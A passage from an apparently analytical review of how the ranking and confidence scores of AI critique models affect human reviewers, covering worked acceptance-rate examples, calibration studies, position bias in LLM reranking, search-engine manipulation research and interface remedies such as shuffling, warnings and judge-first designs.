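| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

If the valid critiques come first and second, reviewers accept an average of 0.80 + 0.64 = 1.44 valid critiques and 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.13 invalid ones per list. If the valid critiques come last, they accept an average of 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56 valid critiques and 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.52 invalid ones. If the order is random, each place holds a valid critique two-fifths of the time. The valid column adds up to 2.48 and the invalid column to 0.59, so reviewers accept an average of 0.4 × 2.48 = 0.99 valid critiques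 and 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.35 invalid ones.

The critic writes the same five critiques in each case, but 8 per cent of the accepted critiques are invalid with the best order, 26 per cent with a random order and 48 per cent with the worst.

Counting pairs helps to find where the critic's ranking stops beating random order. Two valid and three invalid critiques make six valid-invalid pairs, and AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the valid critique ranks higher. The table compares random order with six of the ten possible arrangements.

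| Places of the valid critiques | Pairs in the right order | Valid critiques accepted | Invalid critiques accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 6 of 6 | 1.44 | 0.13 |
| 1st and 4th | 4 of 6 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 4 of 6 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| 1st and 5th | 3 of 6 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| Random order | 3 of 6 on average | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3 of 6 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 4th and 5th | 0 of 6 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

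The ranking stops beating random order when only about three of the six pairs are right, which is an AUROC of 0.5. The exact point depends on which critique comes first. With three pairs right, the list does better than random order on both counts if the valid critiques are first and fifth, but worse on both if they are second and fourth. Even with four pairs right, a list with an invalid critique at the top can lead reviewers to accept slightly more invalid critiques than random order does. First place matters so much because it accounts for about half of the invalid column. AUROC counts every pair equally, so it can miss the most harmful mistakes.

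A critic that ranks badly enough could be worse than no critic. If the valid critiques are at the bottom, the list does net harm when accepting an invalid critique does slightly more harm than accepting a valid one does good. The harm would have to be 2.8 times the good if the critiques were in random order, and 11 times if the valid ones were at the top.

These results assume that reviewers behave the same way whatever the order. If they knew the order was random, they might stop favouring the top and accept only 10 per cent of the invalid critiques they examined at any rank. They would then accept 0.19 invalid critiques per list instead of 0.35. If reviewers still trusted the critic's ranking, only the perfect arrangement of the ten would lead to fewer, at 0.13. Reviewers might also read further when the first critiques are poor, as people did with reversed search results, and this would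 reduce the harm from a bad ranking.

### When the work has no flaw

If the work is perfect, all five critiques are invalid, and reviewers accept 0.59 of them on average, whatever the order. Nearly half of reviewers would accept at least one. Better ranking cannot help, because it only compares the critiques with one another.

Recognising flawless work requires an absolute judgement. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to give a separate "critiqueability" score, the probability that an answer contains a flaw. A system could use this score to decide whether to request critiques, and use the helpfulness score to judge the critiques it gets. The first decision needs a cut-off, so it depends on how well the critiqueability score is calibrated.

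Some models raise far fewer false alarms than others when they check sound work. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) asked models to check backtests, which are tests of investment strategies on past data. Some of the backtests contained a flaw. Four models all found most of the flaws, but on 48 clean submissions DeepSeek and Gemini raised no false alarms, GPT-4.1 mini raised 8 and GPT-4o mini raised 38. The prompt also affected the false alarm rate. An open-ended prompt led to false alarms on 93.8 per cent of clean code submissions. In another comparison, a prompt designed with clean submissions in mind reduced DeepSeek's rate from 20.8 per cent to zero, and the model still found every flaw.

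In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI systems on 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Each system reviewed copies with planted errors and one copy without. The highest detection rates for planted errors were 71 per cent in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. On the copies without planted errors, most systems had a false-positive rate below 10 per cent, and comments about mathematics were the main source of mistakes.

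Reviewers might see more doubtful comments than that rate suggests, because Zubeldia and colleagues checked only the comments on these copies that a model had selected as clear claims of error. The model left out points that were tentative or open to interpretation.

Letting a critic report no flaw creates the opposite risk, that it will miss real flaws. At every setting in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the models accepted at least 45 per cent of the wrong patches. If 17 per cent of incoming patches were wrong, a patch that passed review would still have about an 11 per cent chance of being wrong. These figures may overstate the models' error rate, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked.

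A critic can even praise a flaw. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes an instruction file for AI coding agents that referred to a nonexistent folder. A human reviewer caught the mistake, but an AI reviewer listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths. The study presents this as an illustration, not as evidence of how often such errors happen.

### How well critics' scores predict validity

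Few studies compare a critic's confidence in each critique with an independent record of whether the critique is valid. *A-ProS* (2026) comes fairly close. One model wrote solutions to competitive programming problems. When a solution failed, a second model, the critic, wrote a debugging hint and rated from 1 to 5 how likely the next attempt was to succeed. The study tested three critics, each with two solution writers, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0.2 to 1.

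The calibration errors were large, between 0.366 and 0.530. But when one critic, DeepSeek-R1, worked with GPT-5, the success rate rose sharply with the critic's confidence. Its scores could help pick out the better hints, even though they greatly overstated the chance of success. The other two critics gave high confidence to many hints that did not lead to success.

Part of the calibration error comes from the scale. The lowest rating counted as a 20 per cent chance of success, but only 4.6 to 9.6 per cent of hints, depending on the critic, led directly to an accepted solution, so even a critic that gave every hint the lowest rating would have looked overconfident. Success is also an imperfect measure of validity, because a hint can identify a real bug in a program that still fails for another reason.

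*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, the study of investment tests, found that even when models judged clean submissions with confidence above 0.85, 35 per cent of those judgements were false alarms. In another test, which gave models four different roles, the risk manager and the sceptical reviewer produced 11 of the 12 false alarms and reported lower average confidence than the other two. A filter that removed low-confidence warnings would therefore tend to remove more from the roles that raised more false alarms, so this seems to be the right direction for confidence to move, although the study describes it as the wrong one.

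Other research suggests that a model's confidence is often better for ranking its answers than for estimating the probability that each is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones well across several model families, but calibration errors were still high. If critics are similar, their scores would be more useful for sorting critiques than as probabilities. But that study tested answers to ordinary tasks, and judging a critique may be harder. In *ReviewScore* (2025), language models agreed only moderately with people about which criticisms in peer reviews were misinformed. They agreed significantly more when they checked a criticism's individual premises.

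Stated confidence may also leave out information that the model has. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the models' internal activity. The probes had an AUROC above 0.98 for every model, at least 0.30 higher than the best outward signal. But they were little or no better than chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong.

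Detecting an error is different from judging its importance, and a confidence score could be calibrated for one but not the other. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to look for bugs in 20 software projects. AI judges considered about 85 per cent of the reported bugs real, and a person who graded a sample mostly agreed. But for every model, fewer than 9 per cent of the reports matched bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix only 21 to 27 per cent of the reported bugs within ten years.

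An agent that gave every report a score of 0.85 would be well calibrated about whether the bugs were real, but a reader who took 0.85 as the chance that a bug was worth fixing would probably be badly wrong. Saunders and colleagues' helpfulness score has the same ambiguity, since it combines whether a critique is valid with whether it is helpful.

### Rankings that change with the order of the input

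A language model can rank the same items differently when they arrive in a different order. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) asked three small open models to rank lists of 25 films or books for a particular user, and shuffled each list 20 times. They calculated the rankings from the models' internal probabilities, so the differences cannot come from random variation in the models' writing.

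Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without any correction, the average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, so 15 to 21 per cent of pairs changed order between one shuffle and another. The method that most often put a relevant item in the top five gave the least consistent rankings.

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) moved one irrelevant item through all 25 places in the input and kept the others in the same order. Its average rank in the output varied by about three places. It ranked highest when it was early in the input but not first.

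Ranking systems differ in which input positions they favour. In one of Bito and colleagues' tests, items late in the input were more likely to reach the top five. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) found that a widely used ranking model did worse when the relevant passage was not at the beginning. The model in *ResRank* (2026) also did best with the most promising passages first, and reversing the input lowered its average score by more than six points. A designer therefore cannot assume that a critic favours the comment it reads first.

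None of these studies involved critiques, and larger models may behave differently. But if pairs of critiques changed order at the rate in Bito and colleagues' study, about one of the six pairs in the worked example would flip whenever someone shuffled the input. That could move an invalid critique into first place. Two reviewers might then see different top critiques only because the critic received the same critiques in a different order.

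Input order can affect a ranking when a model compares all the items at once. Zhang and colleagues found that scoring each item separately eliminated this effect, but the rankings were less accurate. Saunders and colleagues' model scored each critique separately, so the order of the critiques could not have affected their scores.

### Biased rankings and people's opinions

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) described five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They reported that biased search rankings could shift these voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more, and by much more in some groups. They could also disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, by Epstein, Robertson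 and colleagues (2017), replicated the effect with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

In a later replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) studied 1,137 Americans without strong views on their assigned topic, which was artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. Participants had up to 15 minutes to use an imitation search engine with 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group saw the pages sorted from most to least favourable to one side, another saw the reverse order, and a third saw the two sides alternate.

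The number of people in the biased groups who chose the favoured opinion rose by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent in relative terms in the three experiments. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, or from about 50 to 63 per cent. Reordering the same pages produced a change of 13 percentage points, which is still substantial.

Noticing the bias may not protect people from it. In that experiment, 38.2 per cent of people in the biased groups noticed it. Epstein and Li also note that in one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6 per cent who noticed the bias shifted even further than the others. But people were not randomly assigned to notice it, and someone who opened many one-sided pages would have had more chances both to be persuaded and to notice the bias.

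The results do not show that people trusted the ranking either. A person who read only the first screen saw arguments for one side, and those arguments could have changed their mind. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, from the same laboratory, reports a larger relative increase of 51.5 per cent when the researchers changed the order of YouTube videos. Epstein was involved in all these studies, so replications by independent groups would add support.

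By analogy, the order of critiques could affect a reviewer's verdict even if the reviewer correctly judged each one they read. Suppose a critic puts four valid but minor points about wording above a serious factual error. A reviewer who stops after the fourth point would miss the error and rate the work too highly.

### Learning how reliable a critic is

Nobody appears to have measured whether reviewers learn a critic's reliability from feedback. Reviewers could in principle do this, but they would need many cases. Suppose 80 per cent of a critic's top comments are valid. After finding out whether 25 of them were valid, a reviewer could estimate that share only to within about 16 percentage points, and after 100 comments, to within about 8.

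Feedback in ordinary work is also likely to be one-sided. If a reviewer accepts an invalid critique, the person whose work was critiqued may object, but a valid critique that the reviewer rejects may never come up again. Reviewers would then hear about their wrong acceptances more often than their wrong rejections. They would learn least about critiques at the bottom of the list, which they seldom read.

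Even complete feedback on accepted critiques may not reveal what is wrong with the critic. With the valid critiques at the bottom, the reviewer would accept about 108 critiques in 100 lists and learn that 52 were invalid. That would be a clear warning, but it wouldn't show whether the critic writes few valid critiques, in which case the reviewer should rely on it less, or ranks them badly, in which case the reviewer should read further down the list.

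Without outside feedback, reviewers have only their own judgements. These are somewhat informative, because a careful reviewer will reject many bad critiques. But trust bias makes the critic look better than it is. If every top critique were invalid, the reviewer in the example would still accept 30 per cent of them and might count those as successes.

One experiment suggests that repeated exposure alone does not teach people to correct for a biased ranking. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, people who saw similarly biased search results several times shifted further towards the favoured candidate each time. The increase in support was 14.3 per cent after the first search and 22.6 per cent after the third. Each search also gave people more one-sided material to read, so the larger shift does not show that they came to trust the ranking more.

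A reviewer's experience with one critic may not apply to the next. In Paina and colleagues' study, between 64 and 73 per cent of the reports from three of the models were real bugs, compared with between 89 and 95 per cent for others. A reviewer used to nine real bugs in every ten reports would trust the reports too much if a software update replaced the model with one whose reports contained only seven in ten.

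## Tested ways to reduce the effect of order

Reviewers would need many cases to learn how far to trust a critic's ranking, so it may be easier to change what they see or when they see it. Researchers have tested several such changes, but mostly on search results, code files and single AI recommendations. Of the tests described here, only the field experiment mentioned earlier involved AI comments on people's work. In that experiment, a code-review assistant either gave its opinion at the start or waited for questions.

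### Showing results in a grid

Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, tested whether arranging items in a grid would weaken the effect of position by making their ranking unclear. Items in a grid might be ranked across or down, or not at all, whereas a single column clearly shows which comes first.

Eighty German students had eight minutes to research two treatments for Bechterew's disease, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Each treatment had a page of nine results, which half the students saw as a list and half as a three-by-three grid. A separate group of 24 students had ranked the results by how trustworthy they looked. Within each layout, half the students doing the research saw the most trustworthy-looking results first and half saw them last.

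| Average per student | List, best first | List, best last | Grid, best first | Grid, best last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results looked at before the first click | 2.85 | 5.33 | 4.48 | 5.45 |
| Opened from the three most trustworthy | 2.53 | 1.53 | 2.35 | 2.28 |
| Opened from the three least trustworthy | 0.93 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Arguments recalled from the most trustworthy pages | 5.85 | 4.00 | 5.55 | 5.40 |

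Reversing the order of the list reduced the number of arguments from trustworthy pages by almost a third, while reversing the grid made no significant difference to any of these measures. When the order was good, the grid did almost as well as the list, although students using it looked at more results before choosing one. The experiment had only 20 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of position in the grid.

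The students didn't know how the grid was sorted. Kammerer and Gerjets think that telling them the order could reduce the benefit, and that people might favour the upper rows of a larger grid. Position did seem to matter in the grid of tours and the rows of films described earlier.

The students could also judge a page's quality by its source, such as a health ministry or a forum. A critic's comments all come from the same source, so a reviewer who can't rely on rank has to judge each comment by reading it. A grid might encourage reviewers to do that, but it leaves little room for long comments.

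Another possibility is to group items. Kammerer and Gerjets sorted results into objective, subjective and commercial columns, and students opened more objective results and fewer commercial ones than with a list. A critique display could similarly group comments by the part of the work they concern. This would make the overall ranking less prominent, but comments would still be ordered within each group.

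### Warning people about the ranking

A warning could reduce trust in the ranking and encourage people to read further. Epstein and colleagues tested two warnings in their experiments on biased search results about the 2015 British election. Participants could read 30 results, spread over five pages, about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They were split into three groups of 1,200. The first group saw no warning, the second saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and the third saw the banner plus a label on each result showing which candidate it favoured.

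| People who saw a biased ranking | No warning | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Increase among people who showed awareness of the bias | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Increase among everyone else | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The banner reduced the effect by about 43 per cent, and the banner and labels together reduced it by about 65 per cent. The labels seem to have worked partly by changing what people read. They changed how people spread their clicks and reading time across the results, whereas the banner alone made no significant difference to either. The labels showed that the results began to favour the other side at the 16th place, and people opened more pages around there.

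People who noticed the bias showed a larger shift than those who didn't, but only when there was no warning. Noticing that results are one-sided may not help people much unless they also understand that the ranking could influence them.

Only alternating the results between the two candidates prevented the shift completely. Alternation is reasonable for two sides of an election, but alternating valid and invalid critiques would put an invalid one in first or second place. The detailed labels don't suit critiques well either, because a system that knew which critiques were invalid could remove them.

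A more realistic warning would be that the critic's ranking is sometimes wrong. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of searches about vaccination in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear factual information. By analogy, it might help to tell reviewers how often the critic's top comments have proved invalid, although someone would have to check a sample of them.

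Warnings could also make people too suspicious. More people turned against the favoured candidate when they saw the banner and labels than when they saw no warning. A reviewer might similarly reject a valid critique because it was at the top.

### Putting the most important items first

If people take less care with later items, putting the items that need the most care first can at least help. Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) tried this in *An empirical study on code review activity prediction in practice*. They had 29 professional developers review changes to five files at a time, either in alphabetical order or with the "hot-spots" first. Hot-spots were files that had received a comment or needed revision when colleagues originally reviewed them. The researchers paired the developers so that both members reviewed the same changes in different orders.

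Developers wrote 23 per cent more comments when the hot-spots came first. The share of their comments that targeted hot-spots rose to 53 per cent, and the share of hot-spots they identified rose to 28 per cent. Olewicki and colleagues report these increases as 13 and 8 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points. The median review took 11.4 minutes with either order.

These results assume perfect predictions, because the researchers already knew which files were hot-spots. A real tool would have to predict them, and the team's own models had median F1 scores (a combined measure of missed files and false alarms) of 40 to 62 per cent. Even with perfect predictions, reviewers missed more than 70 per cent of the hot-spots.

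Reviewers who leave more comments have not necessarily found more defects. A comment may be a request for clarification or a complaint about formatting, and Rahman and colleagues found that files with comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix. Olewicki and colleagues cite a study of five Microsoft projects in which 34.5 per cent of review comments did not lead to a code change. Hot-spots are also an imperfect standard, because they would contain position bias if the original reviewers worked through the files alphabetically and commented more on the early ones.

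Counting known defects avoids this problem. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 93 developers completed more than 150 reviews. Developers who read the test files first found a larger share of the defects in the tests than developers who read the main code first, and the same share of the defects in the main code. Bacchelli (2022), in slides about what appears to be the same experiment, puts the increase for the test defect at 250 per cent. Reading the tests first seems to have improved review of the tests without harming review of the main code, though a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

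Sorting files by the size of the change is simpler than predicting hot-spots. Bagirov and colleagues applied this order to past reviews, and according to Bouraffa and colleagues, it put the problematic files higher than alphabetical order did. But no reviewer used the new order, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have helped reviewers find more problems.

A critic's ranking already tries to put the most important comments first, so for critiques this remedy amounts to improving the ranking.

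### Shuffling the list

Random order prevents any item from always having the best place, but each reader can still favour whatever comes first. In the earlier example of five critiques, reviewers accepted a valid critique 80 per cent of the time at the top and 24 per cent at the bottom. If each reviewer sees the critiques in a random order, every valid one has the same average chance of acceptance, about 50 per cent. But in any one reviewer's list, a valid critique's chance still depends just as much on where it was randomly placed.

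Shuffling also discards the benefit of a good ranking. In the example, it would help only if the critic's ranking were about as bad as a random order, or worse.

Random order is more useful when several reviewers judge the same work. Suppose a team accepts a critique only if at least two of three reviewers do. If all three see the same invalid critique at the top, each accepts it with probability 0.3, and the team accepts it about 22 per cent of the time. If each reviewer sees a separately shuffled list, each accepts it with an average probability of 0.118, and the team accepts it only about 4 per cent of the time. Part of this improvement comes from moving the critique away from the top, and the rest comes from shuffling each list separately. If all three saw the same random order, the team would accept the critique about 6 per cent of the time, because an order that placed it near the top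 would affect all three reviewers at once.

A system can also shuffle a small share of lists to measure position bias and keep the critic's ranking for the rest. Suppose it shuffles 500 of every 10,000 lists and the critic would otherwise have ranked them all perfectly. With the numbers in the example, reviewers would accept about 224 fewer valid critiques, a loss of 1.6 per cent, and about 112 more invalid ones. About 300 of the shuffled lists would have an invalid critique at the top, roughly the number of judgements needed to detect a ten-point difference in acceptance between the top and a lower place.

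The developers could use this measurement to correct the record of accepted critiques before training or assessing the critic with it, but it would not make any reviewer less biased. The developers would still need experts to check which of the shuffled critiques were valid, and reviewers who learned that some lists were random might change how they read all the lists.

### Making a judgement before seeing the AI's

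People who form their own opinion before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's tendency to accept advice automatically. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

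In one forcing design, people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
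| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall accuracy, apparently because they also made people more sceptical of good advice. By a rough calculation from the table, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67 per cent if they used a forcing design.

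Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. People rated the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking answered significantly better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

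Other evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Making a diagnosis first did not fully protect people from the AI's errors, but this comparison can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's feedback first.

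If reviewers write down their own view first, it may be better to hide that view from the critic. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, compared an AI that gave its opinion before the clinician with one that gave it afterwards. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the AI went second, but in only 3 per cent when it went first. A critic that sees the reviewer's notes might likewise repeat them, and the reviewer could mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

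For critiques, a reviewer who judges first would read the work and note any flaws before opening the critic's list of comments. This could reduce the critic's overall influence without changing how the reviewer treats the first comment relative to the fifth. Making comments easier to check might address both the critic's overall influence and the effect of comment order. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A comment that links to the relevant passage might meet that condition.

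### Requiring a verdict on every item

A display could also require reviewers to accept or reject every critique before they finish. This stops reviewers from leaving the lower critiques unread, but it doesn't remove trust bias. The table applies this requirement to the five-critique example, assuming that reviewers read everything and otherwise judge as before.

| Order of the critiques | Valid accepted, free reading | Invalid accepted, free reading | Valid accepted, all judged | Invalid accepted, all judged |
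|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid ones first | 1.44 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.35 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| Valid ones last | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

Requiring reviewers to give a verdict on every critique helps most when the ranking is bad, because they then consider valid critiques at the bottom of the list that they would otherwise miss. When the ranking is good, they accept few additional valid critiques, and the number of invalid ones they accept more than doubles. Real reviewers might also get tired, or click through the last critiques without reading them.

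Judging every criticism could take a lot of time. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, who had to do this, took almost ten minutes over each one. Ordinary reviewers would probably be quicker, since the scientists' task was to produce careful ratings, but a long list would still be slow to review. The study had no group that could skip criticisms, so it doesn't show how much judging them all improved accuracy.

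### Showing, hiding or rewording confidence

A confidence score gives reviewers a guide to quality other than rank. In principle, a low score could show them that even the top comment is doubtful. But scores could also strengthen the effect of rank, since the first comment in a sorted list has the highest score.

Buçinca and colleagues showed one comparison group the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. That group's results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the AI's suggestion and explanation. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall. But they did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking the AI's advice.

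Whether scores help depends on how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people answered questions, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. Four versions of the AI were each right 66 per cent of the time, but their confidence differed in how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final accuracy ranged from 67 to 78 per cent and was higher when the AI's confidence was more informative. A fifth version was right only 55 per cent of the time, yet its users also reached 78 per cent, presumably because they could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. Each version had only 21 to 23 users, so the individual figures are uncertain.

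For critiques, this suggests testing how well a critic's scores separate valid comments from invalid ones before showing the scores to reviewers. Even informative scores could mislead reviewers who read them as probabilities if the scores are poorly calibrated. Hiding the scores would prevent that mistake, but reviewers would then have only each comment's rank and text to judge it by.

Wording may also matter. In a study mentioned in the medical review, people agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it presented the same kind of information neutrally. A critic could write "check whether the summary gives the right date" instead of "correct the date". Reviewers might then check the work before accepting the comment, but they could also overlook a serious error because the comment sounded tentative.

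These studies attached confidence to a recommendation rather than to each item in a ranked list, so they did not test what reviewers do when a comment near the bottom has a higher score than the one at the top.
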